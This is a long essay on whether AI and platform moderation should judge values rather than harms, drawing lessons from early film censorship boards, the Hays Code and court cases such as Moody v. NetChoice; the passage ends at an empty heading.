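# When AI moderation judges values rather than harms: lessons from film censorship and classification boards

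## What it means to judge values rather than harms

Film boards watch films before their public release and decide whether cinemas may show them, with what cuts, and to people of what age. Governments and film industries began setting them up in the early twentieth century, and many still operate. Online platforms do similar work when they moderate what users post, and they mostly justify it by pointing to harms such as fraud, threats or the sexual abuse of children. Since about 2023, though, researchers have used language models (AI systems that read text and follow written instructions) to score content by the values it expresses. Film boards made this kind of judgement a century ago, when they decided whether a story respected marriage, religion or the nation.

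### The terms

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the leading American case on the subject, describes moderation as filtering, prioritizing and labelling what users wish to post. "Censorship" is harder to define because people on both sides of the argument want to claim the word. *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning* (Moses, 2024) quotes Elon Musk calling moderation "a propaganda word for censorship". Moses, a former moderator, replies that censors want political uniformity, while moderators want as many people as possible to take part safely. A definition based on motives is not much use for film boards, whose members also thought they were protecting people. It is simpler to call it censorship whenever a ministry, a company or anyone else bans or cuts content for everyone.

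Classification means rating content by suitable age or audience, usually with advice on what it contains. Prior restraint is a requirement to get approval before showing or publishing something, so a board whose approval every film needs before release exercises it even if the board never bans a film. Platforms mostly let people publish first, but a filter that checks uploads before anyone sees them comes close to prior restraint. *Content Moderation Online*, by the legal scholars Chiao and Harel (2023), repeats a description of moderation as "a vast system of prior restraint".

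A standard is the rule, written or unwritten, that a board or system applies. Under a harm test, reviewers act on content because it is likely to injure someone, while a value test has them act because of the moral, religious, political or social values the content expresses or offends. Value-aware moderation removes, rates, labels or ranks content according to the values a system finds in it.

### One film under both tests

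Take a film in which a married woman has an affair. Nothing in it is violent, explicit or illegal. The story portrays her sympathetically, and nobody punishes her at the end.

A reviewer who applies a harm test to a film about adultery has to say who the film might hurt, how, and how likely that is. It might distress young children, or some viewers might imitate it. One can at least describe the evidence for either claim, such as reports from parents or a comparison of couples who saw the film with similar couples who did not. That evidence may be weak or expensive to collect, and the imitation study would be very hard to do well, but the distributor knows which claim to answer. A reviewer who finds no harm has to pass the film, even if they disapprove of adultery.

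Under a value test, the reviewer first has to decide whether the film presents adultery with approval. The evidence for that is in the film: whose point of view it favors, how the affair ends, and what the other characters say about it. Reviewers can differ, because a film can show sympathy for a person without approving of what she does, but several of them can watch separately and compare answers. The second question is whether a film *ought* to be allowed to approve of adultery, which evidence cannot settle. Even a survey showing that most people in a country disapprove of affairs would not establish that films must disapprove too. Somebody with authority (a legislature, a church, a company, a viewer choosing for himself) has to decide that. A distributor who proves that his film never hurt anyone therefore hasn't answered the objection, because his disagreement is with whoever set the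 standard.

### Why the line blurs

In practice the two tests overlap. Facebook's rules, as the U.S. Supreme Court described them, put bullying and suicide under "Safety" but hate speech under "Objectionable Content", which is closer to the language of taste. Chiao and Harel point out that anyone can think of examples of hate speech, but that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to explain what the examples have in common. Whoever defines hate speech decides which groups deserve protection and how much contempt a society should tolerate.

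Sexual content has the same problem. In a talk published in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies, recalled that when the company first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed specific things to remove, plus anything else "sexually explicit". The moderators immediately began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands. The policy's writers had thought the phrase was descriptive, but the moderators interpreted it according to their own norms.

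Censors have also presented offence as harm. A Belgian law of 1920 barred children under 16 from films that the national board had not approved for them, which sounds like a harm test. Between 1922 and 1992 the board demanded cuts in 9,727 films, and about 8% of the cuts concerned unfavourable portrayals of marriage and family. In 1936 the colonial authorities in the Belgian Congo adapted the law by replacing the word "children" with "natives".

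The distinction is still useful. One way to tell which test a reviewer is applying is to ask whether good evidence that nobody gets hurt would reverse the verdict. If it would, the reviewer is applying a harm test; otherwise, the reviewer is judging values, even if the stated reason is harm.

### The "Napalm Girl" photograph, 2016

In August 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted on Facebook Nick Ut's Associated Press photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Egeland considered it one of the most significant war photographs ever taken. Facebook saw it as a "display of nudity", according to KQED's *After Facebook Censored Iconic Photo, Norwegian Newspaper Pushed Back*, and removed it. When the newspaper Aftenposten put the picture on its own page, Facebook sent an email, then deleted the picture and the article with it less than 24 hours later, before the editor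 had replied.

The editor, Espen Egil Hansen, responded with an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg. In excerpts printed by KPBS (2016), he complained that Facebook's rules "don't distinguish between child pornography and famous war photographs", and that the company had also blocked Egeland from posting about the dispute. In *Facebook undermines media freedom by removing Vietnam War photo* (2016), the press-freedom group Index on Censorship accepted that a private company may set its own terms, but thought the case showed how much context matters. Norway's prime minister also posted the photograph. Facebook at first defended the removal but reversed it on 9 September, as Euronews' *Facebook backs down over napalm girl photo* (2016) reported.

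Willner thinks this was a failure of sorting. Everyone agrees that Pulitzer-winning photographs belong on Facebook, he argued, but thousands of moderators would have to know which photographs those are. That probably explains the first deletion, but not why Facebook defended the removal after a national newspaper had told it exactly what the picture was. By then the rule itself was in question. In the statement quoted in Rediff's *Facebook reverses move to censor 'napalm girl' photo* (2016), Facebook openly weighed values: because the image was historically important, "the value of permitting sharing" outweighed "the value of protecting the community". Facebook had written its rule against nudity in the name of protection and needed a value judgement to make an exception, which shows that value judgements do not always restrict speech.

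### What follows from a verdict

A reviewer who dislikes the adultery film can ban it, cut it, give it an age rating, attach a warning or, on a platform, rank it lower so that fewer people come across it. The director of a banned film knows about the ban. The audience may not notice a cut, but the distributor had to agree to it or lose the release. Ratings and warnings are public because they only work if people read them.

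Ranking a post lower leaves almost no trace, because most posts never appear in a given person's feed anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court has observed that only a tiny fraction of the billions of posts that could appear there do. An author whose audience halves cannot easily tell whether a system marked down the values in his work or his readers got bored. To find out, he would have to compare many posts across many users, using data that the platform holds.

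The Texas statute in *Moody* forbade platforms to "de-boost" a post because of its viewpoint, but it required them to notify the user and give reasons only when they removed something. A Texan whose post was demoted for its viewpoint would have had no way of learning that the platform had violated the law. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require platforms to give reasons for demotion. Even a small ranking penalty on one value, applied to everything in a feed, can change what millions of people see while giving no single author much to complain about.

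### For and against judging values

People form groups around shared values, and a group that could not prefer its own values would hardly be a group. A religious film club may decline the adultery film without proving that it injures anyone. Some also argue that nobody can avoid choosing between values. According to teaching material from Northeastern University, "neutral" moderation is no default, because a platform that adopts it favours free expression over the welfare of the people whom other users will harass. The choice is even harder to avoid in ranking, because something has to come first. Even a feed ordered by predicted clicks promotes some values over others, though nobody chose them.

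That argument shows that every ordering has consequences for values, but it does not show that a platform should look for the values in a post and act on them, as its supporters sometimes want it to. A feed ordered by date, for example, does not do this.

Chiao and Harel make the best argument against prevention. You would press a button that painlessly stopped one man from assaulting another, but a button that stopped everything the law defines as assault would stop too much. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, so the button would also abolish pats on the back and unexpected hugs. Rules written in advance prohibit too much, and the problem gets worse as the rules get vaguer. A less obvious drawback is that a society that prevents every breach of a norm loses occasions to reconsider it, because people have to decide whether they still believe in a norm when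 someone breaks it. Chiao and Harel conclude that prevention suits "tightly specified, high-stakes expressive acts" governed by stable, widely shared norms.

Sympathy for adultery is very far from that description. But their argument is strongest against bans and upload filters, and much weaker against a label or an age rating, which leaves the film available for people to argue over. They also concede that the volume of online speech favours prevention.

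Willner dismisses the focus on values as "bikeshedding" (arguing about something trivial because the important problem is too difficult) and thinks the real problem is sorting content consistently. In the talk that Iyer transcribed, he described asking twelve full-time Facebook staff, after a year on the job, to decide separately which images they should report as child sexual abuse material. They agreed about 40% of the time. This is his recollection, not a published experiment, but if it is roughly right, even a harm that almost everyone condemns is hard to classify, and "disrespect for marriage" would probably be no easier.

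### Moody v. NetChoice: curation as speech

American law gives private platforms broad freedom to apply value tests. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate. Florida restricted action against news organisations, political candidates and others, and Texas barred platforms from disfavouring posts for their viewpoint. Trade associations sued. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld Texas's, reasoning that moderation is "not speech".

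On 1 July 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court set both rulings aside for a procedural reason. The plaintiffs had challenged the laws as a whole, but neither court had worked out everything the laws covered, such as whether they applied to direct messages or customer reviews on Etsy. The majority still corrected the reasoning in the Texas ruling. The Court had held in 1974 that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticised, and in 1995 that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade admit a gay and lesbian group. Justice Kagan concluded from these cases that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when the compiler lets nearly everything in, and that a government may not override the selection to get a better balance of views. She applied this reasoning to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Texas wanted feeds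 "communicating different values and priorities", she wrote, but the state could not impose that preference.

How far the decision reaches is still unsettled. The majority set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the platform's own. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression*, from the privacy group EPIC, interprets the decision as clearly protecting only the enforcement of a platform's content guidelines. Justice Barrett raised the question that matters most for value-aware moderation. The First Amendment protects people who decide to exclude a message and use an algorithm to carry out that decision, but she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners merely tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful".

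The Florida case has since gone back to the trial court. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle refused to decide it without a trial, but rejected the state's claim that using algorithms or AI removes the protection, because "humans adopt the standards and guidelines". By that reasoning, a company that writes out its values in detail and has a model apply them is probably protected. Whether Barrett's one-word instruction would be protected is still undecided. *Moody* also does not shield platforms from all regulation. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14, finding the law likely content-neutral.

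### Where the comparison with film boards fails

The most important difference between a state board and a platform is power. A state board can make it an offence to show a film, whereas Zuckerberg, in Willner's words, quoted by Moses, "does not own any prisons". In the United States, the First Amendment limits a government board that applies a value test but protects a platform that applies the same one. State and private control can overlap, since the film industry ran some boards itself and governments put pressure on platforms. Two states and several individuals accused the Biden administration of coercing platforms into removing posts about COVID-19, but in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court found that none of them had standing to seek an injunction.

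Scale is the next problem. Belgium's board classified 45,365 films between 1922 and 2003. YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video a minute, according to figures before the court in *Moody*. If the Belgian films averaged an hour and a half, YouTube receives as much footage in under two and a half hours. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech in a single quarter of 2021. Procedures that work for a few hundred films a year, such as having several people watch each film in full and discuss it, do not work at this volume.

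Moderators also have to decide faster than classification boards. A distributor can usually wait for a board because the film will be the same next month, but a post about today's news is worth little by the time an appeal succeeds. Willner spoke of moderators making a thousand decisions a day, which over eight hours allows less than thirty seconds for each.

Finally, users can leave. Moses argues that someone banned from Facebook may be welcome on Truth Social, whereas a film banned by the state cannot lawfully be shown anywhere in the country. This is true, and it makes a platform's value test easier to defend than a government's. The argument is weaker for platforms with over two billion users, such as Facebook and YouTube, and Moses worries about companies with an "almost state-like presence". It is weakest when a platform lowers a post's ranking, because an author has no reason to leave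 over a demotion he never notices.

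## 1907 to 1930: the first film censors list what offends

### Why boards arose

Early film censorship was local. Chicago began requiring a police permit for each film in 1907, and British councils soon decided for themselves what their cinemas could show. A company that disliked one town's ruling could try the next town, but the censor there might want different cuts.

In the United States, states began to take over film censorship. Pennsylvania passed the first state law in June 1911, though its board had no money to start work until 1914. Ohio followed in 1913, and Kansas, Maryland, New York and Virginia had joined them by the time Young published *Motion Pictures; a Study in Social Legislation* (1922). Young mentions a report that film men in Ohio, rather than resisting, had themselves proposed and backed the state's board.

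British film censorship grew out of fire safety law. A film fire at Newmarket killed two women and a girl in 1907, and the next year a crush at a crowded show in Barnsley killed sixteen children. Parliament responded with the Cinematograph Act of 1909, which required cinemas to hold a council licence. *What the censor saw*, a post on the silent film blog The Bioscope, calls the fire risk real but also an excuse, because respectable people disliked the idea of children, both sexes and the working class sitting together in the dark. Councils soon used the licences to control what cinemas showed. They could judge a film before it was shown, whereas under obscenity law, as *The British Board of Film Censors* points out, a court could judge it only afterwards.

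The councils' standards varied widely, and film companies also feared that the government would appoint its own censor. In 1912 exhibitors asked the Home Office for an independent agency, and that November the industry founded the British Board of Film Censors. Distributors paid a fee for each film. Cinemas signed a pledge to show only films the Board had passed. In return, according to the Cinema News and Property Gazette (1913), they received a vellum certificate that the Board could revoke. The Board had no legal power, and any council could overrule it.

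That changed after the First World War. A London cinema showed *Auction of Souls*, a film about the Armenian genocide, without a Board certificate and against the local council's orders, and won the court case that followed. The Home Office then arranged for almost all councils to refuse films that the Board had rejected. The industry had set up the Board as a private censor to keep the state out, but the state now helped to enforce its rulings.

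### Mutual Film v. Ohio

American boards had legal power from the start, and in 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the main challenge to it. Ohio's law required its board to approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". The Mutual Film Corporation, a Detroit distributor, argued that this violated the free-speech guarantee in Ohio's constitution. It also argued that the wording set no standard, so censors would decide by whim and might discriminate against films with a message.

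Justice McKenna (1915), in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, rejected both arguments. Films might convey ideas, he wrote, but so did the theatre and the circus, and states had long licensed those. He also held that showing films was "a business pure and simple" and not part of the press, which is a weak argument, since newspapers are businesses too. He put more weight on danger. He wrote that films were "capable of evil" because they were attractive and men, women and children watched them together, but he cited no evidence that a film had injured anyone.

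His answer on vagueness matters more for anyone who writes a value test. He held that words like "moral" "get precision from the sense and experience of men", and that nobody could list every case in advance. If he was right, sensible censors given similar words should reach similar verdicts.

After the ruling, any state or city could set up a board, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio (1915)* notes that many did. Courts could still overturn a board's decision if it was unreasonable or exceeded the statute. But until the Supreme Court reversed itself in 1952, film-makers could not argue that freedom of speech protected their films.

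### The first year's figures

The British board began work on 1 January 1913 with two certificates, U for everyone and A for films more suitable for adults. The Bioscope, citing the historian Rachael Low, reports that in its first year the board examined 7,488 films, passed 6,681 as U and 627 as A, objected to 166 and rejected 22. These numbers do not add up, and a press cable from February 1914, printed in the Taranaki Herald's *Picture Films* (1914), gives different ones, with 7,486 films examined and 6,861 passed for universal exhibition. The Bioscope's U figure almost certainly has two digits swapped, because 6,861 and 627 make exactly 7,488. That total still leaves out the 22 rejected films, and the sources still differ by two on the number examined. On either count, the board objected to about 2% of films and rejected about 0.3%.

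The films came to 7.6 million feet, or about 2,100 hours of viewing at roughly a foot a second, a common speed for silent film. The Board's own history and the Bioscope differ on whether there were two examiners or four to watch them.

### O'Connor's 43 grounds

The Board started with two fixed rules: no nudity and no living figure of Christ. Otherwise the examiners followed their own sense of what would offend. T. P. O'Connor, a member of Parliament, became the Board's president in 1916, and one of his first tasks was to explain its policy to the Cinema Commission, an inquiry that the National Council of Public Morals had set up that year. The Commission sat from January to July 1917, and O'Connor was a member of it as well as a witness. The Home Secretary told the Commons that it had "no official recognition or authority", and in the same exchange Sir Henry Craik suggested that people with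 an interest in the film trade had largely organised it (Hansard, 1917).

O'Connor gave the Commission 43 grounds on which examiners had cut films. The BBFC, as the Board is now known, reprints the list in its history and says this strictness seemed necessary to earn the trust of the public and the authorities. O'Connor therefore had a reason to make the list long.

| Group | Grounds | Examples |
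|---|---|---|
| Injury, cruelty and crime | 9 | Cruelty to animals; vitriol throwing; the methods of criminals |
| Sexual morals | 19 | Bathing scenes "passing the limits of propriety"; illicit relationships; childbirth |
| Religion | 2 | Irreverent treatment of sacred subjects; the figure of Christ |
| Politics and war | 9 | Relations of capital and labour; British officers in India "in an odious light" |
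| General manners | 4 | Excessive drunkenness; vulgar staging; improper titles |

Some grounds fit two groups. The "white slave traffic" (forced prostitution), for example, concerns both injury and sex, and "realistic horrors of warfare" could go in the first group or the fourth. But however one sorts the list, fewer than a third of the grounds are mainly about people or animals getting hurt.

Even those nine were about what a film depicted. An actor who pretends to throw acid hurts nobody, so any injury had to come later, through imitation or distress. The Commission looked for evidence of this. The Bioscope's *The Cinema* (2007) reprints an exchange in which the Commission's chairman asked boys from Bethnal Green, in east London, whether films about thieves had made them want to do the same. One said yes, but agreed that he liked the adventure and had no wish to steal. J. W. Bunn, an Islington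 headmaster, thought that people who blamed cinemas for juvenile crime were greatly exaggerating. This evidence is thin, but it bears on whether films caused harm. It is hard to think of any testimony that could have settled an objection to "indecorous dancing".

The grounds on sexual morals covered much that was lawful, including married couples in bed. They also covered venereal disease, whatever the film's purpose. *Damaged Goods* (1919) warned about the disease, and some local authorities asked to show it for that reason, but the Board rejected it. A reviewer concerned with preventing harm might well have wanted more people to see it.

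Grounds 15 to 23, in the Board's numbering, dealt with politics and war. Only one, scenes that might give information to the enemy, describes a harm that somebody could check. Four others protected the reputations of public figures and institutions, the Allies, the King's uniform and British officers in India. The list summarised the years 1913 to 1915, so the war explains several of the nine grounds, but not "references to controversial politics" or "relations of capital and labour". In September 1926, four months after Britain's general strike, the Board rejected *Battleship Potemkin*, a Soviet film about a naval mutiny. The Board complained of its violence too, but asked for no cuts, and the Bioscope concludes that the political theme was the real reason.

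The grounds also differed in whether they banned a whole subject or only one side of it. Read literally, the ground on capital and labour excluded films that praised employers as well as films that praised strikers. The ground on India excluded films that showed British officers in a bad light but allowed films that showed them as heroes.

### How past cuts became the rule

O'Connor compiled his list of 43 rules from the Board's annual reports, which gave the reasons for examiners' objections to scenes, rather than from a set of rules written in 1912. Several of his grounds, including cruelty to animals, indecorous dancing and executions, already appear in the press cable about the Board's first year. The University of Westminster's *Classified*, however, describes the grounds as "laid down for the guidance of examiners". Both descriptions can be true, because a record of past cuts becomes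 a set of rules once examiners consult it before making new ones.

Courts also turn past decisions into rules, but a lawyer can read the old case and argue that the new one is different. O'Connor's list included no cases, so a film-maker could see that the Board had once cut something about capital and labour, but not whether it was a riot or a conversation about wages. For most silent films, the Board's public database has only the title, date, distributor, certificate and length of the cuts. The Board also kept its examiners' names secret, so nobody outside could learn an examiner's habits and plan for them.

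By 1919 the Board's list of reasons for objecting to films had grown to 67. According to the newspaper report *Film Censoring*, it objected to 300 of the 2,155 films it examined in 1929. That is about 14%, up from 2% in 1913. Much of the increase came from longer films, which gave examiners more to object to, but objections per foot of film also roughly doubled.

The Church Times' *Censors of the cinema* (1920) defended this way of working, arguing that O'Connor's staff could do more good than a state censor with "necessarily arbitrary and inflexible standards". According to its summary of the Board's 1919 report, the Board distinguished crimes of love, "even if guilty love", from the pursuit of lust. It would accept a story about the seduction of a young woman if the treatment was restrained, but not if the film suggested that she was morally justified in giving in to escape poverty or dull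 work. A sympathetic film about adultery might therefore have passed in Britain, depending on what the examiner took its message to be.

Film-makers who knew the Board's list of 43 grounds still could not predict its decisions. The drug habit was one of the grounds, and the Board rejected *Cocaine* in May 1922. Its producer, Herbert Wilcox, got it shown in Manchester anyway, and the Board then passed it under the title *While London Sleeps*. *Human Wreckage*, a campaigning film against drugs, stayed banned. In 1928 the Board refused Wilcox's *Dawn*, about a British nurse whom the Germans had shot in the war, because it might revive anti-German feeling. None of the 43 grounds protected Germans, who were the enemy when the list was drawn up in 1917. In 1929 the examiners found the French experimental film *The Seashell and the Clergyman* almost meaningless but rejected it because "if there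 is a meaning, it is doubtless objectionable."

### Could a film-maker have predicted the ruling?

Pennsylvania's law required its board to reject films it considered "sacrilegious, obscene, indecent, or immoral". Those four adjectives alone give little guidance to a director with a script about an affair. Ohio's wording was worse, because a film had to show merit to be approved. Taken literally, it would have barred a bleak drama that taught nothing and amused nobody, even if the drama offended no one.

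But Pennsylvania's board also published rules. Its 1918 edition has 24 of them, and Young sorts the forbidden scenes into offences against sex, person, property, religion and the state. Some rules are quite precise. The board would reject scenes of couples living in adultery, even if the story came from a classic book. Women could smoke on screen, but not in a "suggestive or degrading" manner. A director could tell from these rules that the board was likely to object to the adultery film, but not which films were safe, because another rule covered films that set up "false standards of conduct", whether or not they came under the other headings.

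Ireland's parliament discussed the problem openly. The government's bill of 1923 would have banned films contrary to "good morals or social order". In the Oireachtas' *Censorship of Films Bill, 1923* (1923), the record of the debate, Deputy Johnson objected that a censor might ban scenes of luxury because they made the poor envious. The minister, Kevin O'Higgins, replied that social order had a definite meaning. When someone called out "Tell us what it is," he answered roughly that people should win others over by reason, not force, a test that would have been hard to apply to a film comedy. Johnson proposed "public morality" instead, a phrase from the constitution, and O'Higgins accepted it, though Johnson admitted that it was "almost as loose" and that people agreed on public morals only until someone asked them for a definition.

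The final text of the Oireachtas' *Censorship of Films Act, 1923* (1923) required the censor to pass a film unless he was "of opinion" that it was indecent, obscene or blasphemous, would tend to teach "principles contrary to public morality", or would otherwise be "subversive of public morality". His opinion alone was enough to ban a film. A distributor could appeal to a board of nine, and the censor then had to give the board his reasons in writing. In the first year he banned 100 films, and the appeal board changed four decisions.

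Ireland's first film censor, James Montgomery, boasted that he knew nothing of film and took the Ten Commandments as his guide, according to Century Ireland. Rockett (2000), in *Protecting the Family and the Nation*, found that Montgomery used the phrase "subversive of public morality" whenever the more specific words did not fit. In 1924 he applied it to *My Husband's Wives*, reasoning that since divorced people could not legally remarry in Ireland, films should not show them doing so. He also banned *True as Steel* despite its moral ending, in which a married businessman goes home after an affair and his wife forgives him.

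By Rockett's figures, Montgomery banned about 1,750 films between 1924 and 1940, while the British board banned 178. Distributors had often cut films before sending them to Montgomery, and they seldom sent him those that Britain had banned. The two censors worked under different rules, so this is not a clean test of McKenna's theory that common sense makes such words precise, but it counts against the theory. A comparison within Ireland is stronger evidence because the wording stayed the same. IFCO, the Irish classification office, still works under the 1923 Act, yet Montgomery was responsible for about 70% of the roughly 2,500 films that Ireland had banned by 2000.

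Distributors were shocked enough to boycott Ireland in 1924, but gave up within six months. After that, they could at least learn the censor's views from his rulings. Anyone who had followed them knew that he would not accept divorce on screen, and might even have guessed the exception he made in 1936, when he let *The Great Ziegfeld* keep its hero's divorce and remarriage because they had really happened.

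## 1930 to 1968: Hollywood's written moral code

O'Connor's 43 grounds recorded what British examiners had already cut. In 1930 the big American film companies went further and wrote down the moral principles their films should follow, along with detailed rules. Their reasons were largely commercial. According to Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, more than 60% of their American sales and nearly all their foreign sales came from places with official censors. Sound also made cuts expensive, because removing a few feet of film put the speech out of sync with the picture, so it was cheaper to deal with objections before filming.

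### Who wrote it

The companies worked through their trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, known as the Hays Office after its president, the Republican politician Will Hays. In 1927 it had issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", compiled from the cuts that state and foreign censors made. Irving Thalberg, who ran production at MGM, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, then each drafted a replacement. Thalberg wanted little more than the old list and argued that a commercial film's only purpose was to entertain. Lord, whom Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, had recruited, believed that films could improve mankind.

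The chapter *Censorship and Self-Regulation* credits Lord and Quigley with writing the Code. Maltby, who worked from the association's files, describes it as closer to a committee's work. Producers condensed Lord's draft, and the published text put his three general principles above an expanded version of the 1927 list. Lord's arguments for the rules went into a separate document, the "Reasons", which the association omitted when it published the Code on 31 March 1930. Both sides agreed to keep the Catholic role secret.

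### What it said

*The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, which the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America adopted, begins by forbidding any film that would "lower the moral standards of those who see it". Films must present "correct standards of life", as far as drama allows, and must not ridicule the law or create sympathy for breaking it. Particular rules follow under twelve headings. Some aim to prevent imitation, such as a ban on showing in detail how to rob a safe. Clergymen may not be villains or comic characters. Adultery is "sometimes necessary plot material", but a film must not justify it or make it attractive.

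The rule on interracial relationships had no such allowance: "Miscegenation (sex relationships between the white and black races) is forbidden." A film could show a murder if it condemned the murderer, but it could not show a loving marriage between a black woman and a white man. The Reasons explain at some length why films must not mock ministers of religion, but give no reason for the ban on interracial relationships. About thirty states outlawed interracial marriage at the time.

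The Code's first general principle resembles a harm test, but the supposed harm is a change in viewers' values, so someone has to decide which values are better before anyone can look for damage. The Payne Fund Studies, a five-year American research programme, included twelve investigations of films and children. By Maltby's account, they found that films could arouse emotion and influence attitudes, but mainly reinforced values the audience already held. The sponsors publicised more alarming findings, and a popular digest printed the most sensational confessions of young people who blamed films for their crimes. Enforcement of the Code became stricter soon afterwards.

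The Code gave film-makers much better guidance than "sacrilegious, obscene, indecent, or immoral". The Reasons even cover the sympathetic adultery film. They allow an audience to feel sorry for a sinner and understand what led her to sin, but not to sympathize with the sin itself. The director of that film would know that the affair was allowed and that the problem was the ending, in which nobody suffers.

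### From script to seal

At first, when the association's staff objected to a film, a "jury" of production heads from the member companies decided the matter. Each of them might later need leniency for a film of their own. In December 1932 the jury let *A Farewell to Arms* through on the grounds that the quality of Hemingway's novel excused the film's breach of the code.

Kochberg's *Censorship and Classification* gives the usual account, in which producers short of money ignored the Code until 1934. Maltby thinks the industry later exaggerated its own bad behaviour to make its reform look more impressive. The association had made script submission compulsory in September 1931, and by the end of that year the Code had reduced censor boards' cuts by 30 to 50%. Still, everyone agrees that enforcement tightened in 1934. In June the association abolished the jury and created the Production Code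 Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman who had handled the association's publicity.

A studio would send Breen's office a script, or sometimes a play or novel it hoped to buy, and his staff had 72 hours to reply. The reply was formally only advice, because the office had no power to reject a script, but a studio that ignored it risked paying for a film it could not release. The two sides then negotiated, and writers often put in material they expected to lose, hoping to keep something else. When the director Josef von Sternberg described a planned scene as a "romantic interlude", Breen told him, in much coarser words, that the office could help him make a story about adultery if he would call it that. According to an article in Filmindia (1940), there were 26,808 written opinions interpreting the Code from 1934 to 1938, or about a hundred a week.

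The staff then watched the finished film and filled in a chart. The film blog I See a Dark Theater describes the one for *Too Late for Tears* (1949), which recorded whether each main character was sympathetic, what crimes the film showed and what happened to the criminals. The staff marked both murderous leads as unsympathetic but, oddly, left the adultery box blank. A film that passed received a numbered certificate, which covered only exact copies of the print the staff had seen. Every print displayed the office's seal. A producer who lost could appeal only to the association's board.

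The association also set a fine of $25,000 for releasing a film without the seal. Maltby calls this window dressing. Nobody tried to collect it, and an attempt would probably have broken antitrust law. The studios' cinemas mattered much more. The largest companies owned most of the big-city theatres that showed new films first, and those first runs brought in about 70% of revenue. Because these companies refused to handle unsealed films, an independent producer who made one had little hope of earning back its cost.

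### Compensating moral values in *The Letter*

Thalberg had proposed that borderline films include "compensating moral values". As Breen applied the idea, a film could show wrongdoing if the story as a whole condemned it, which usually meant punishing the guilty. If the audience was supposed to like a character, the writers could make him innocent instead. Scalar's *Censorship of Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 Movie* (2015) quotes the letter in which Breen told the producer of *Rebecca* that the script violated the Code. In the novel the hero has murdered his first wife, but in the film she dies when she trips and hits her head.

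Punishment was the solution for *The Letter*, based on a play by W. Somerset Maugham. Leslie Crosbie, a planter's wife in Malaya, shoots her lover dead and claims he attacked her. Her lawyer buys back a letter that would have convicted her, and the jury acquits her. On 18 April 1938 Breen wrote to Jack Warner that his office could not approve the story. TCM, the classic-film channel, quotes his objections to the murder, to "all the sordid details" of the affair, and to the dead man's other mistress, who was Chinese. TCM's notes on the office's file give the grounds as adultery and unpunished murder.

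In December 1939 a Warner writer told his producer he had "a scheme" to get past the censors while following the play closely. He and Howard Koch kept the affair, the killing and the acquittal. They turned the victim's mistress into his Eurasian wife and had her stab Leslie to death at the end. That left a second murderer unpunished, so they had a policeman stop her as she leaves. The office passed the film, which came out in 1940 with Bette Davis as Leslie and received seven Academy Award nominations.

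Most of what Breen had objected to remained in the film. The audience watched a clever, fascinating woman get away with murder for an hour and a half, and then a few minutes of retribution made the film acceptable. The Reasons specifically warned that later punishment did not excuse evil so attractive that the audience forgot the condemnation. But it was much easier for reviewers to agree on whether Leslie dies than to establish whether a million viewers secretly wanted her to escape, and the office had three days to answer a script.

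Turning the Chinese mistress into a wife dealt with the illicit sex, but it does not explain why she also became half European. The Code's ban on interracial relationships covered only "the white and black races", so it did not apply to a white man and a Chinese woman. The Hays Office was probably applying the ban more widely than its wording, though the surviving notes record only that the studio changed the character to placate the office.

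Films with clear moral endings became vague about what had happened earlier in the story. Jason Joy, who ran the association's script reviews until 1932, had encouraged scenes from which a "sophisticated mind" could draw conclusions that would mean nothing to a child. In *Camille* (1936), it is hard to tell when or how the heroine sins. The office also learned to recognize such hints, and in 1935 it made Paramount cut a shot of rain falling on a door in *The Devil Is a Woman* because the image stood for prostitution.

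### The Legion of Decency

Breen owed his new office to a campaign he had helped organise. While working for Hays, he wrote constantly to Quigley and to sympathetic Jesuits about how to force the studios to obey the Code. He persuaded the Bishop of Los Angeles to seek a public condemnation of bad films, and in April 1934 a committee of bishops announced the Legion of Decency. Catholics who joined it signed a pledge to stay away from films that offended "decency and Christian morality".

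The only large boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the last studio resisting Breen, owned many cinemas. Receipts reportedly fell by 40%. The association's board held an emergency meeting on 13 June and gave Breen the powers he wanted. Maltby argues that the campaign was designed to frighten producers without doing them much economic damage, and that Hays, who had long wanted stricter enforcement, let the Catholics get it for him. Some Catholics, including Father Lord, thought Quigley and Breen had sold the Legion out to the producers.

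It is therefore hard to say whether the Church controlled the studios or served their interests. The Church gained lasting influence over films that people of every religion watched. The studios held off federal regulation and kept their profitable trade practices, including bundling films, which independent cinemas wanted Congress to ban.

From 1936 the Legion rated films on a scale from A-I, suitable for everyone, to C, condemned. Most of the raters were women volunteers. Studios sent most of their films to its New York office before release and recut many of them. Albert Van Schmus, who worked for the Code office, later said the Church had so much more influence than the far more numerous Protestants because Catholics were better organised and lived in the big cities, where the studios made their money.

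The evidence that condemnation cost a film money is mixed, and studios could not tell in advance whether it would help or hurt. The Legion's director conceded that its attacks might have helped *The French Line* (1954). In 1956 Cardinal Spellman denounced *Baby Doll* from his pulpit without having seen it, and Catholic groups threatened some cinemas with six-month boycotts. The film's director, Elia Kazan, admitted that the attack hurt and that the film never made a profit, though one historian suggests it was simply a mediocre film.

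### The German consul

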